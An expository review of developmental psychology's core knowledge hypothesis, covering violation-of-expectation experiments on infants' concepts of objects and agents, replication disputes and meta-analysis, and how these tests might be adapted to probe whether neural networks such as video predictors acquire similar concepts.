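# Testing whether AI systems acquire infant-like concepts of objects and agents

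## The core knowledge hypothesis and the questions it raises about AI

According to the core knowledge hypothesis in developmental psychology, humans have a few early, specialised systems for representing objects, agents, number and places, among other things, and children's later learning builds on these systems. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard University, developed the hypothesis over several decades, drawing largely on experiments in which infants watch simple events while researchers time how long they look. The infants don't need to speak or follow instructions, so the method is fairly easy to adapt to machines. Since about 2018, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have shown computer systems similar events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and measured the systems' responses.

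One reason to test AI systems for infant-like concepts is practical. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that AI might have to start with the abilities infants have if it is to think as flexibly as a human adult, whether engineers build those abilities in or the system learns them. Another reason is theoretical. A machine has neither a human body nor an evolutionary past, so if it came to divide the world into objects and agents, that would be a hint that this default ontology (the basic kinds of thing into which a learner sorts the world without instruction) does not depend on human biology alone.

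### What infants are supposed to know

In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that the mind has four core systems, for objects, agents, number and the geometry of places, with a possible fifth for social partners. They reject both the view of Locke, Hume and later many neural-network researchers, who saw the mind as a single learning system that finds regularities in whatever it encounters, and that of evolutionary psychologists, who tend to describe a large collection of special-purpose devices. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) raises the number of core systems to six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry.

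She places these systems between perception and belief. Like perception, they work from birth, automatically and without awareness, but like beliefs, they concern things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an untouched block or the aim behind a movement. She also argues that humans share them with many other animals and keep them unchanged into adulthood. Spelke et al. (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, had already pointed out that studies of children show new concepts arising alongside the early ones rather than replacing them.

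For inanimate objects, the principles are these:

- Cohesion: an object moves as a connected, bounded whole. Pull a cup by its handle and the rest of the cup comes too.
- Continuity: an object moves along a connected path, without jumps in space or time. A toy cannot go behind one screen and come out from behind another without crossing the gap between them.
- Solidity: two solid objects cannot pass through each other.
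- Contact: objects change one another's motion only if they touch.

Object permanence, the principle that an object still exists when out of sight, follows from continuity. The lists of principles vary somewhat between publications. Spelke (1994) defined continuity as motion on connected and unobstructed paths, which includes solidity, while her recent summary lists solidity separately. Different studies can therefore describe the same impossible event as a violation of either continuity or solidity.

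Agents are things that move themselves and act to achieve goals: people, animals and, in many experiments, cartoon shapes without faces or limbs. Goal attribution means treating an agent's action as aimed at a particular object, not merely at a place or a movement. Suppose a hand reaches several times for a ball on the left, and the ball then swaps places with a second toy. An observer who attributes a goal expects the hand to reach for the ball in its new position. The efficiency expectation is that an agent will take the route to its goal that requires the least effort, given its surroundings. For example, an observer with this expectation expects an agent that used to go around a wall to go straight once the wall is removed.

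It is less clear how far the rules for objects also apply to agents. Spelke and Kinzler wrote that they do not, so infants would accept an agent whose path had a break in it. By 2024, Spelke held that infants also treat agents as physical bodies, which cannot teleport or pass through walls. Anyone designing a test with agents has to choose between these accounts.

The hypothesis also includes limits on infants' abilities, which matter as much as the principles when comparing infants with machines. Infants can keep track of only about three objects at once. When ten-month-olds watch a toy duck and a shoe come out in turn from behind a single screen, they seem equally content to find one object there or two, even though they can tell a duck from a shoe. A machine with the same system as infants should fail in the same cases, and one that succeeded in all of them would be using a different,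 perhaps better, system.

AI researchers do not always keep to these boundaries. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), a large collection of tests for AI systems that work with video, bases its "knowledge" category on Spelke's framework, but its physics tasks include fluid dynamics, reflection and refraction. Spelke and Kinzler specifically denied that infants have a system for reasoning about liquids, and none of the principles above concerns light. A good score on those tasks would therefore be evidence of physical knowledge in a broad sense, but little evidence of core knowledge.

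### Rival accounts

Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated the study of early cognition for much of the 20th century, thought that infants begin with no concept of an object. In *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, Piaget (1955) described the infant's first world as a flow of shifting images centred on the infant's own activity. In his account, the child slowly learns to coordinate sucking, looking and grasping, and through these actions builds up a world of permanent objects and comes to see itself as one object among others.

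His main evidence came from how infants search for hidden objects. Infants under eight or nine months typically do not look for a toy they have just watched someone hide. Slightly older infants do, but after finding it several times at place A, they often go back to A even when they have seen it go to place B. According to Johnson (2020), in the review *Object Concept*, psychologists have replicated this "A-not-B error" hundreds of times and still disagree about its cause. Linda Smith and colleagues obtained it without hiding a toy, which suggests that a habit of reaching can produce it. In the 1970s, the psychologist Tom Bower pressed an older objection, that a young infant may know where the toy is but be unable to organise the reach. As Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) recount in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, that argument led researchers to tests that require no reaching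 and compare how long infants look at a possible and an impossible event.

Renée Baillargeon, who ran many of those tests, agrees with Spelke about the principles but gives learning a larger role. In *Infants' Physical World*, Baillargeon (2004) reports that infants of two and a half months, the youngest anyone had then tested, notice some violations of continuity and solidity, and she thinks both principles are probably innate. Yet infants keep missing other violations of the same principles for months. They expect a tall object to stick up above a short screen at about 3.5 months and to stick out of a short container at about 7.5 months, but they don't notice that a short cover could not have hidden it until about 12 months.

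Baillargeon proposes that an infant forms a sparse description of each event and applies the principles only to what the description includes. Infants learn separately for each kind of event that height matters, and only then include it in their descriptions of that kind. Consistent with this, she and a colleague used three pairs of demonstrations to teach 9.5-month-olds about height in events with covers, and the infants retained what they learned after a day's delay. If she is right, a learner can have a principle and still miss a plain violation of it, so one failed test is weak evidence that an infant or a machine lacks the principle.

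Other psychologists doubt that principles are needed. In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) tried to explain why infants seem sensitive to hidden objects in looking tests at 3.5 months but do not retrieve them until 8 months. They proposed that knowledge of a hidden object comes in degrees. General learning mechanisms gradually strengthen the infant's representation of the object, and a weak representation may be enough to make the infant look longer, while reaching past an obstacle requires a much stronger one. On this view, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether an infant has object permanence.

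Researchers also disagree about how infants understand agents. Stojnić and colleagues describe three positions. Spelke holds that infants have a single set of abstract concepts, Baillargeon that they grasp something of agents' mental states, and Amanda Woodward that they come to understand actions piecemeal by performing them.

Studies of newborns should settle whether the object concept is innate, but so far they have not. Four-month-olds who see the two ends of a moving rod sticking out from behind a box take it for one rod. Newborns in the same experiment responded only to the visible pieces. Johnson concludes from this and related work that there is no innate object concept as such, since an infant who does not perceive that one thing is hiding another can hardly have a concept of hidden things. Spelke points to a later study in which newborns did perceive a whole rod, provided that it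 moved in rapid jumps, a kind of motion that suits the older, subcortical parts of the visual system. Both results may be sound. Together they show that the answer depends heavily on the display, so they are a weak basis for either a strong claim of innateness or a strong denial. Spelke (1998) wrote that studies of infants had not yet ruled out any position between knowledge shaped wholly by encounters with objects and knowledge wholly independent of them. She has since taken the position that core systems work from birth, and she calls a system innate if it is present and functional at the infant's first informative encounter with the things it applies to.

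### The machines

The AI systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a video, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the network, engineers run it on examples, measure the error in its output, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In supervised training, people provide the right answers, such as the label "ball" for a picture of a ball. In self-supervised training, the training program hides part of a video or text, the network predicts the missing part, and the hidden part serves as the right answer.

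A representation here is the pattern of numbers that an input produces inside the network. Researchers often want to know what information this pattern carries, for example whether it contains the position of a ball that is no longer visible.

A video predictor is a neural network that learns, without labels, to fill in hidden or future parts of videos. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained one on recordings from cameras that young children wore. It receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches of a second frame, from 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The error is the squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. V-JEPA 2, another video predictor, predicts a learned summary of the missing region rather than its pixels, a method known as latent prediction,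 so it doesn't have to reproduce details such as every leaf on a tree. Neither training procedure refers to objects, so if either network develops something like an object concept, it does so because the concept helps it fill in what is missing.

Two other kinds of system, multimodal language models and video generators, need different tests. A multimodal language model takes images or video as well as text and answers in text, so researchers can ask it where the ball went. It has also learned from enormous amounts of writing, which includes many descriptions of hidden balls. A video generator produces video from a prompt, an image or an earlier clip, so researchers can check whether the balls in its videos stay solid and keep existing.

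### Behaviour, representation and origin

A claim that some system "has object permanence" can mean that it behaves as if it had the concept, or that something inside it represents the hidden object and affects what it does. People who make the claim often also imply something about how the system acquired the concept. The example of a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out is enough to show that these are separate questions.

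Suppose a video predictor is shown a ball disappearing behind the left side of a screen, and its prediction error jumps when the ball fails to reappear on the right. It has behaved as if it expected the ball, but nothing impossible has happened yet, since the ball may have stopped behind the screen. An adult might be a little puzzled but would still be sure the ball was there. A better test of object permanence is to lift the screen and show a bare floor. A system whose error jumps when the ball fails to reappear, but not when the floor is bare, has learned something about the timing of balls and screens, and perhaps nothing about permanence.

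A correct reaction doesn't show whether the network represents the ball while it is hidden. The network may have learned only that when a round patch vanishes at one edge of a dark rectangle, a round patch usually appears later at the other edge. In that case, nothing in the network represents the hidden ball. Margoni and colleagues make the same distinction for infants, between conceptual interpretations of a long look, which credit the infant with an expectation, and non-conceptual ones, which appeal to such things as a preference for familiar sights. They accept that researchers have to rule out non-conceptual interpretations case by case.

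The opposite mismatch is also possible. A network might encode the ball's position behind the screen perfectly but not use that information in its output, as when a language model answers that the ball has gone. Aw and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2 and similar systems in their comparisons may have useful representations even when they do poorly on a task, because those representations may not be accessible without further training. The infant who looks longer at 3.5 months but does not reach until 8 months may be in a similar position.

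Two systems could match in behaviour and representation but differ in origin. Spelke favours a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the infant's object system resembles the physics engine of a video game, which keeps a list of objects with their sizes, positions and motions and updates it at every time step. In such a program, a ball persists behind a screen because a programmer put it on the list. A neural network might learn an equivalent list by watching many videos. Aw and colleagues note that "innate" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the content of a concept is built in or only the machinery for learning it.

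Experiments with a ball that passes behind a screen suggest that both experience and brain growth help infants anticipate where it will reappear. Johnson and colleagues found that six-month-olds look ahead to that place more often than four-month-olds do. After a few trials with the ball in full view, four-month-olds did about as well as the older infants, which favours experience as an explanation, though the gain faded within half an hour. But infant rhesus monkeys at five weeks already look ahead about as often as four-month-old humans, and they improve much faster from there. Johnson takes this as a sign that brain growth matters as well as experience.

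## Looking-time experiments on objects and agents

Most of the evidence for core knowledge comes from violation of expectation, a method in which researchers time how long infants look at possible and impossible events. If infants look longer at the impossible event, researchers conclude that it violated an expectation. The method grew out of habituation experiments, which rely on infants getting bored with a display they have seen many times and looking longer at something new.

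### The procedure

In a typical experiment, an infant sits on a parent's lap facing a small stage, where hidden experimenters move the objects. Two observers watch the infant through peepholes and press a button for as long as the infant looks at the stage. They can't see the events and don't know their order. The parent closes their eyes or wears glasses that block the view, so as not to influence the infant. The session then goes through these steps:

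1. The experimenters repeat one display until the infant's looking time falls to a set level, usually half of what it was on the first three trials (habituation). Some experimenters use a fixed number of showings instead (familiarisation).
2. They show two test events that are as alike as possible, except that one breaks the principle in question.
3. They let each trial run until the infant looks away, usually for two seconds in a row, and record the total looking time.
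4. They show the impossible event first to half of the infants and the possible event first to the other half (counterbalancing), because infants tire and the first event may get longer looks whatever it is.
5. They show a control group the same movements in a setting where nothing impossible happens. If this group has the same preference, the movements themselves explain it.

Margoni and colleagues point out that repetition in a violation-of-expectation experiment only gets infants used to strange equipment, because they should arrive with the expectation already. In an ordinary habituation experiment, repetition makes one display old and the other new, and without it infants would have no reason to prefer either. Amy Needham and Renée Baillargeon ran a violation-of-expectation experiment without repetition. They showed 4.5-month-olds a gloved hand that let go of a box, either on a platform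 or in mid-air beside it, and the box stayed where it was in both cases. Infants looked longer at the box in mid-air, but not if the hand kept hold of it.

Extra trials can also remove infants' surprise. Baillargeon and a colleague showed 5.5-month-olds a tall toy rabbit that passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half, yet never appeared in the window. Infants looked longer at this than at a rabbit too short to reach the window. Other infants, who had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, looked equally long at both events. Presumably they worked out that one rabbit had gone behind the screen and a different one had come out. Both groups saw the same test events, so the events' appearance can't explain the difference between the groups.

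### The rotating screen

A test of object permanence established the method. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) placed a yellow box behind a wooden screen that lay flat on the floor of a stage. They then raised the screen towards the box, like a drawbridge, so that it hid the box. In the possible event, the screen turned 120 degrees, stopped where it met the box, and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen turned a full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone, then swung back to reveal the box still in place. The experimenters did this with a one-way mirror and a second, matching stage that had no box in the screen's path. When the screen reached 120 degrees, they switched the lights so that infants saw the second stage.

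The box is hidden when the screen makes its full swing, so infants will find the swing odd only if they assume that the box is still there and that the screen can't pass through it. The experiment therefore tests permanence and solidity together.

The sample included 21 infants aged 4 months 24 days to 5 months 26 days, with an average age of 5 months 12 days. Seven others did not finish because they became fussy or an experimenter made a mistake. In the habituation phase, the infants watched the screen swing through 180 degrees with no box on the stage. They took about seven trials on average to lose interest. The experimenters then introduced the box and alternated the two test events for three pairs of trials. Eleven infants saw the impossible event first, and ten saw the possible event first.

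The habituation display was thus the same as the impossible event but without the box. Both test events added the box, but only the possible event also changed the movement, to a shorter swing. An infant who forgot the box once it was out of sight would see a familiar movement in the impossible event and a new one in the possible event, and so should look longer at the possible event. An infant who remembered the box should look longer at the impossible event.

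The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials. If they had no real preference, a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in 10,000. In the control experiment, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's way, and 22 other infants showed no overall preference. However, those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, so the full swing seems to have some appeal of its own.

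Two years later, Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger infants and slightly different equipment. The screen now stopped at 112 degrees in the possible event, and the control group saw no box at all. These were the average looking times in her main experiments:

| Infants | Full swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months, box in the path | 29.2 s | 17.7 s |
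| 4.5 months, no box | 15.1 s | 16.2 s |
| 3.5 to 4 months, box in the path, fast habituators | 23.8 s | 14.7 s |
| 3.5 to 4 months, box in the path, slow habituators | 23.5 s | 27.7 s |

The younger group as a whole showed no reliable preference. Baillargeon noticed the split between fast and slow habituators only when she examined the data, which makes it weak evidence, so she repeated the experiment with 24 new infants and a Mr Potato Head toy in place of the box. The fast habituators again looked longer at the impossible event (22.0 seconds against 14.2), and the slow ones again did not. It is unclear what the slow habituators lacked. They were also fussier during the test, perhaps because they had already spent longer watching the screen, so they may just have been tired.

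The second row of the table shows that infants who had just become bored with the full swing looked at the new, shorter swing only about a second longer. Perhaps the full swing is more interesting in itself, which offsets the appeal of the new movement. Either way, novelty had a weaker effect than the design assumes, and the case for object permanence depends more on the control groups than on the claim that infants overcame a preference for novelty. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, later argued that preferences for novel and familiar displays explain the whole effect.

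### Whole objects, barriers and counting

Before infants can expect an object to persist, they have to perceive it as one object. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, studied this using ordinary habituation, without an impossible event. They showed 16 infants, about four months old, a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. They then removed the block and showed, in turn, a complete moving rod and two rod pieces with a gap between them. Infants who had perceived a single rod should find the complete rod familiar and the broken one new.

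Infants in the experimental group looked 32.2 seconds longer at the broken rod on its first showing than they had on the last habituation trial, but only 0.6 seconds longer at the complete rod. Another 16 infants, who had seen only the top of the rod move during habituation, looked about eight seconds longer at each rod, so the broken rod is not more attractive in itself. The experimental group no longer showed a reliable preference on the second pair of trials.

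When the rod stood still behind the block, the effect disappeared. Infants looked 4.6 seconds longer at the broken rod and 3.5 seconds longer at the complete one, although control groups that had seen either rod in full view could tell the two apart. Adults would see a single rod in the stationary display because its ends line up and match in colour. The infants seemed to rely on common motion, whereas Gestalt psychologists had proposed that people see the simplest, most regular arrangement from the start. A further experiment suggested that the infants took the stationary rod to continue behind the block but had no definite idea of its hidden shape.

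*Gestalt relations and object perception* reviews earlier experiments relevant to cohesion. Three- and five-month-old infants saw two adjacent objects of different colours, textures and shapes. When the objects moved separately, the infants' looking and reaching indicated that they perceived two things. When the objects stood still or moved together, the infants treated them as one despite their differences.

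Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992), in *Origins of knowledge*, tested what infants infer about motion they can't see. In one experiment, described by Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) in *Object individuation in young infants*, four-month-olds watched an experimenter hold a ball above a gap in a raised surface, then drop it behind a screen. When the screen was raised, the ball was on the floor below. After habituation, the infants looked longer if the ball was too wide to have fitted through the gap. Across their experiments, Spelke and colleagues found that infants' reactions were consistent with continuity and solidity, but not with gravity or with inertia, the tendency of a moving object to keep going smoothly in the same direction. Spelke et al. later tested specifically for sensitivity to inertia and found no sign of it at four or six months.

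These failures make the successes more convincing. If infants looked longer at whatever adults find strange, they should also have reacted to violations of gravity and inertia. The gravity result seems to conflict with the earlier one, in which a box hanging in mid-air surprised infants of nearly the same age. Perhaps both results hold because infants have learned that a visible object needs support, but don't use gravity to work out where a hidden object will end up.

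Another question is how infants decide how many objects they have seen. Counting requires choosing what to count, since a pack of cards has 52 cards but four suits. Philosophers use the word "sortal" for a concept that determines both what to count and whether something is the same thing as before. In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) proposed that infants begin with one very general sortal, "object", which they apply using position and movement, and only later acquire specific ones such as "duck" and "ball".

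Their first experiment, with 24 ten-month-olds, tested whether infants use movement to count. Half of the infants saw two screens with a space between them. An object came out to the left of the left screen and went back, then an identical object came out to the right of the right screen and went back. Nothing crossed the space, so there had to be two objects. When the experimenter removed the screens, these infants looked for 9.3 seconds on average if there was one object and 7.5 seconds if there were two. On introductory trials without the movements, they had looked slightly longer at two. The other half saw one object travel back and forth across the space, and they looked longer when removing the screens revealed two objects.

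In the second experiment, a toy duck came out from one side of a single wide screen and a foam ball from the other. This time a group of 16 infants gave no indication of expecting two toys. They looked for 7.3 seconds at one toy and 10.3 seconds at two, much like a baseline group that had seen no movements (8.3 and 11.7 seconds). A third group, which saw the same events after a brief look at both toys together, looked about equally at both outcomes (6.7 and 6.8 seconds). In that group, 5 of 16 infants looked longer at two toys, compared with 15 of 16 in the first group. Success therefore meant a departure from the baseline preference for two toys, rather than a longer look at the impossible outcome.

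The infants who failed might not have noticed that the duck and the ball were different. Xu and Carey checked this in a third experiment by leaving the toys in view for as long as infants wanted to look. Infants who saw one duck after another grew bored, while those who saw a duck alternate with a ball did not, so they had noticed the difference but hadn't used it to conclude that there were two toys. Infants drew that conclusion by 12 months, but the age depends on the task. Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, found that infants as young as 4.5 months could use some features to tell objects apart in a less demanding test.

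### Agents and their goals

When its surroundings change, an agent may have to move in a new way to reach the same goal. Experimenters can use this to test whether an infant's interest in goals is stronger than its interest in novelty, much as the rotating-screen experiment does with objects.

In 1998, Amanda Woodward published a series of experiments on reaching. Infants watched a person repeatedly reach for and grasp one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In the test events, the hand either followed the old path to the other toy or took a new path to the original toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, even though the movement was familiar. They did not do this when a rod about the size of an arm touched the toy. Woodward found a similar but weaker pattern at five months and a clear one at six. The rod control matters because a moving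 thing might draw attention to whatever it touches, and infants would then notice a change of toy without attributing a goal to anyone. The rod also touched the toy, so contact alone can't explain the result.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), by György Gergely and colleagues, tested whether infants expect agents to act efficiently. During habituation, twelve-month-olds watched a computer animation in which a small circle jumped over a wall to reach a large circle. The wall then disappeared, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight to the large one. The infants looked longer at the jump, which was familiar but now wasteful. Another group had seen the same jump during habituation, but with the wall out of the way, so the jump was never necessary. That group did not look longer at the jump in the test.

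*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a later paper from the same research group, reports that nine-month-olds also interpret such animations in terms of goals. It argues that infants begin with teleological explanations, which explain an action by its outcome, and later extend them to refer to desires and beliefs. For example, a teleological explanation of why the chicken crossed the road is "to get to the other side", whereas a mentalistic one is that it wanted to be on the other side. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, likewise describes infants' reasoning about goals as teleological. On this account, an infant can expect an agent to act efficiently without any idea that the agent has a mind.

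An even simpler explanation is that infants may have learned that agents usually move in straight lines along the ground, so a needless jump would look odd regardless of its efficiency. Shari Liu and Spelke addressed this in 2017 in three experiments with a total of 60 six-month-olds. The agents had to take a curved path over an obstacle, so a rule about straight lines could not predict which of two curves they should take. Infants still responded to how efficient the path was, even when the agent had previously acted inefficiently, so they were not just expecting it to repeat its earlier behavior. The experiments support the view that infants are sensitive to efficiency, at least in the simple sense of whether a path is unnecessarily long.

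The table lists the youngest age at which these experiments, or others reviewed in the same papers, found each expectation. Each age is an upper limit, because infants may have the expectation before any experiment has detected it.

| Principle or ability | Youngest age reported | Key study |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion: things that move separately are separate objects | 3 months | Experiments reviewed in *Gestalt relations and object perception* |
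| Unity of a moving object with its middle hidden | About 4 months | Kellman and Spelke |
| Object permanence, tested together with solidity | 3.5 months, fast habituators only | Baillargeon, 1987 |
| Continuity and solidity | 2.5 months for some violations, 4 months for a ball dropped behind a screen | Baillargeon's 2004 review; Spelke and colleagues |
| Inertia | Not found at 4 or 6 months | Spelke et al. |
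| Counting objects by their movements | 4 months | Spelke and Kestenbaum, 1986, the model for Xu and Carey |
| Counting objects by their kind or features | 12 months, or 4.5 months in an easier task | Xu and Carey; Wilcox |
| Goal attribution | 5 months, more clearly at 6 | Woodward, 1998 |
| Efficiency expectation | 6 months | Liu and Spelke, 2017 |

### From longer looks to concepts

A reliable difference in looking time shows that infants can tell two events apart. With a good control group, it also shows that they are responding to how the parts of an event fit together, such as a swinging screen and a box in its path, and not to one part alone. Margoni and colleagues go further, arguing that the infants had the relevant knowledge, used it to predict an outcome, and looked for an explanation when the prediction failed. Most of the experiments support this account less well than the first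 two conclusions, because a long look alone could reflect either a search for an explanation or just attention to something odd. The experiment with the two rabbits is better evidence for the account, since a hint about how the trick worked removed the effect.

A long look can also fit more than one expectation. In an older experiment that Xu and Carey discuss, a toy went behind a screen and a different toy came out, and nine-month-olds showed surprise. They may have realised that there were two toys, or they may have thought that one toy had turned into another. Xu and Carey therefore removed the screen and let infants see how many toys there were.

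Equal looking is even harder to interpret. In the experiment with the stationary rod, Kellman and Spelke took it to mean that infants had no definite view of what the block hid. In the experiment with the duck and the ball, it was a sign of success, because the infants had overcome a preference for looking at two toys. The infants who habituated slowly to the rotating screen may have looked equally only because they were tired. A null result is weak evidence that infants lack a concept unless the experimenters can show that the infants were attentive, noticed the relevant features, and had no other preference that could hide the effect.

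Looking times also don't measure how firmly an infant holds an expectation. They depend on how interesting the toys are, how long the experimenters let a trial run, and when they count an infant as having looked away. The difference in average looking time between the two outcomes was 11.5 seconds for Baillargeon's 4.5-month-olds and 1.8 seconds for Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds with two screens, but this doesn't show that the younger infants held their expectation more firmly. Infants within each group also varied a lot. Three of the 12 infants in Xu and Carey's group did not look longer at the impossible outcome, and Baillargeon's infants looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 20.6 seconds.

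Looking times at a single age can't show where a concept came from. Baillargeon suggested that her youngest infants succeeded either because they were born with the notion of a permanent object or because they were born with a learning mechanism that could arrive at it from a few observations. Even before they can reach properly, infants stretch out their arms towards objects, and at about three months they begin to bring things they are holding to where they can see them. They would therefore have had many chances to notice that a hand can cover a toy without making it disappear.

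## Replications and rival explanations of the infant findings

In the 1960s and 1970s, Tom Bower ran the first experiments that tested object permanence without requiring infants to reach. He recorded whether they followed a moving object behind a screen and looked for it to come out again, and concluded that they had object permanence by five months. According to Margoni and colleagues, other researchers found flaws in the experiments, explained the results in ways compatible with Piaget's theory, or failed to reproduce them. The looking-time experiments that followed have held up better, but critics have questioned them since the late 1980s. Some accept the looking times but dispute what they mean, while others doubt that such small samples show anything.

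### Familiar and new events

Infants sometimes prefer what they have already seen, although habituation is supposed to make them prefer something new. According to a well-known model by Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames, infants look longer at a familiar display until they have finished taking it in, then switch to new displays. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiments together, designed *ManyBabies 5* to test how this switch depends on the infant's age and on how familiar and complex the display is.

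The switch matters for the rotating-screen experiment because the impossible event repeated the full swing from the habituation phase. Infants who had not finished taking in that movement might have looked longer at it for that reason alone. Bogartz and colleagues expressed the problem as an equation:

Looking time = L ± CS ± CB ± P

L is how long infants look in general. CS is the effect of a change in the screen's swing since habituation, added if the swing has changed and subtracted if it has not. CB works the same way for a change in whether the block is behind the screen. P is the effect of impossibility, added for the impossible event and subtracted for the others. CS is positive for infants who prefer new movements and negative for those who prefer familiar ones.

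The infants in the original experiment had got used to a full swing with no block, so the equation gives these looking times for the two test events:

- Full swing with the block (impossible): L − CS + CB + P
- Shorter swing with the block (possible): L + CS + CB − P

The difference in looking time between the impossible and possible events is 2P − 2CS, where P is the effect of impossibility and CS is the effect of a new movement. Infants will look longer at the impossible event if its impossibility holds their attention, but also if they just prefer the familiar movement. The original design can't separate these explanations. However, if infants have first got used to the shorter swing with the block, the full swing is the new movement, and the difference becomes 2P + 2CS. Averaging the two differences cancels CS and leaves 2P, provided that CS is the same in both groups.

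In their first experiment, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants aged about five and a half months, 12 to each of three events: the full swing with no block, the shorter swing with the block, and the impossible event. All the infants then saw these three events and a shorter swing with no block. Their looking times depended on how each event compared with the one they had got used to, not on whether it was possible. In the second experiment, 52 infants first saw a screen move with no block either three or seven times. Those who had seen it three times were more likely to prefer the familiar movement, as Hunter and Ames's model predicts. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that the original study should not count as evidence of object permanence or solidity.

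*Eight-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Possible and Impossible Events* (Cashon and Cohen, 2000) extended the experiment to older infants, using computer animations instead of a real screen and block. Later critics of the conceptual interpretation cite its results as further support for a perceptual one.

These experiments show that a preference for familiar movements could have produced the original result, but they are weaker evidence that it did. With only 12 infants in a group, an experiment could easily miss a real effect of impossibility. A third of the infants in the first experiment had also watched the screen pass through the block until they lost interest, which may have taught them to expect it.

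Baillargeon's control groups are also hard to explain with the equation. When there is no block and nothing impossible happens, it predicts a difference of −2CS. If P were zero, it would predict the same difference with a block. Yet Baillargeon's 4.5-month-olds preferred the full swing only when a block was in the way. A familiarity explanation would have to add that the block's arrival makes infants more interested in a familiar movement. That is possible, since a new object might disrupt what they had learned about the display, but the equation has no term for it.

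Margoni and colleagues, including Baillargeon, use these controls to defend the experiment. Even if familiarity explains the rotating-screen result, it can't explain every result. In the experiment with the box released in mid-air, for example, there were no earlier trials to make either event familiar.

### The dispute over the method

In 2022, the developmental psychologist Markus Paulus argued that infant psychology should stop relying on violation of expectation altogether. Critics of the method complain that infants sometimes look longer at the expected event and sometimes at the unexpected one, which lets researchers interpret either result as they like. Margoni and colleagues argue that better control conditions would fix this, and they distinguish two kinds that address different doubts.

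A study of fairness tested two rival explanations of its main finding. Nine-month-olds watched a person divide two items between two moving, talking penguin puppets, and looked longer if one puppet got both. To test whether infants simply found a lopsided display more striking, the researchers ran a control condition in which the puppets neither moved nor talked. Infants looked equally at the two outcomes, although the display was just as lopsided. A second control tested whether infants expect similar individuals to have similar numbers of things, without any notion of fair division. The person lifted covers to reveal items that the puppets already had, and again the infants looked equally at the two outcomes.

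Margoni and colleagues also cite evidence that the strength of an infant's looking-time response can be a stable trait. The infants who reacted most strongly at 11 months to an object passing through an obstacle also reacted most strongly at 17 months to an object that stayed up without support. Their reactions at 17 months predicted how much their parents said they were bothered, at age three, by things they didn't understand, but not how much they were drawn to new things. If looking times were mostly noise, they should not predict anything years later. The finding is less useful for identifying what infants understand, because a child could consistently puzzle over odd events without representing them in terms of solidity or support.

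The best evidence on whether the effect is real comes from pooling many experiments. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, collected 76 studies of objects and agents, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. That is an average of 25 infants per study. They calculated two differences for each study:

- Violation of expectation: looking time on the first unexpected test event minus looking time on the first expected one.
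- Perceptual novelty: looking time on the first expected test event minus looking time on the last habituation or familiarisation trial.

Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at expected events than at the last familiar one. The second difference measures the response to something that looks new but isn't surprising. In standardised units, which allow comparison between studies, the effects were 0.29 and 0.24, and they did not differ to a statistically significant degree. An effect of 0.29 is modest, and an experiment with 25 infants will often fail to detect it. Even so, 62 of the 76 studies found longer looking at the unexpected event, which doesn't fit the complaint that the effect is as likely to go in one direction as the other.

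Publication bias could have inflated the figure, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Kunin and colleagues found signs of this bias with one test but not with another. When they corrected for it, the effect fell to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method, but remained clearly above zero.

They also tested whether infants' apparent surprise was only a response to perceptual novelty. Infants responded more to perceptual novelty in studies that habituated them than in studies that showed them a fixed number of trials, but their response to unexpected events was no larger. Similarly, among infants shown a fixed number of trials, those who had lost interest by the end responded more to novelty than those who had not, but no more to unexpected events. If longer looks at unexpected events came mainly from unfinished habituation, as the familiarity explanation suggests for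 the rotating screen, these two groups should have differed in their response to those events. The size of the response to unexpected events also did not depend on whether the expected event looked newer than the unexpected one.

This is good evidence against a purely perceptual explanation of the whole literature. It doesn't settle the argument over the rotating screen, because the oldest paper in the collection dates from 2005 and most of the studies concern agents. It also doesn't show which expectation was behind any particular long look. The effect was smaller in older infants, which fits poorly with the view that it grows as infants learn more. But older infants also looked for less time at everything, so perhaps the displays bored them.

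### Looking and searching

Two-year-olds fail search tasks based on a principle that much younger infants seem to have. In one of Spelke and colleagues' looking-time experiments, four-month-olds got used to seeing an object fall to the floor of a stage. The experimenters then added a shelf above the floor, put a screen in front, and dropped the object behind it. When they removed the screen, infants looked longer if the object lay on the floor, under the shelf, than if it lay on the shelf. Hood and colleagues, in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, turned experiments like this into search tasks, in which children had to find the hidden object. The two-year-olds' searches showed no knowledge of solidity or support.

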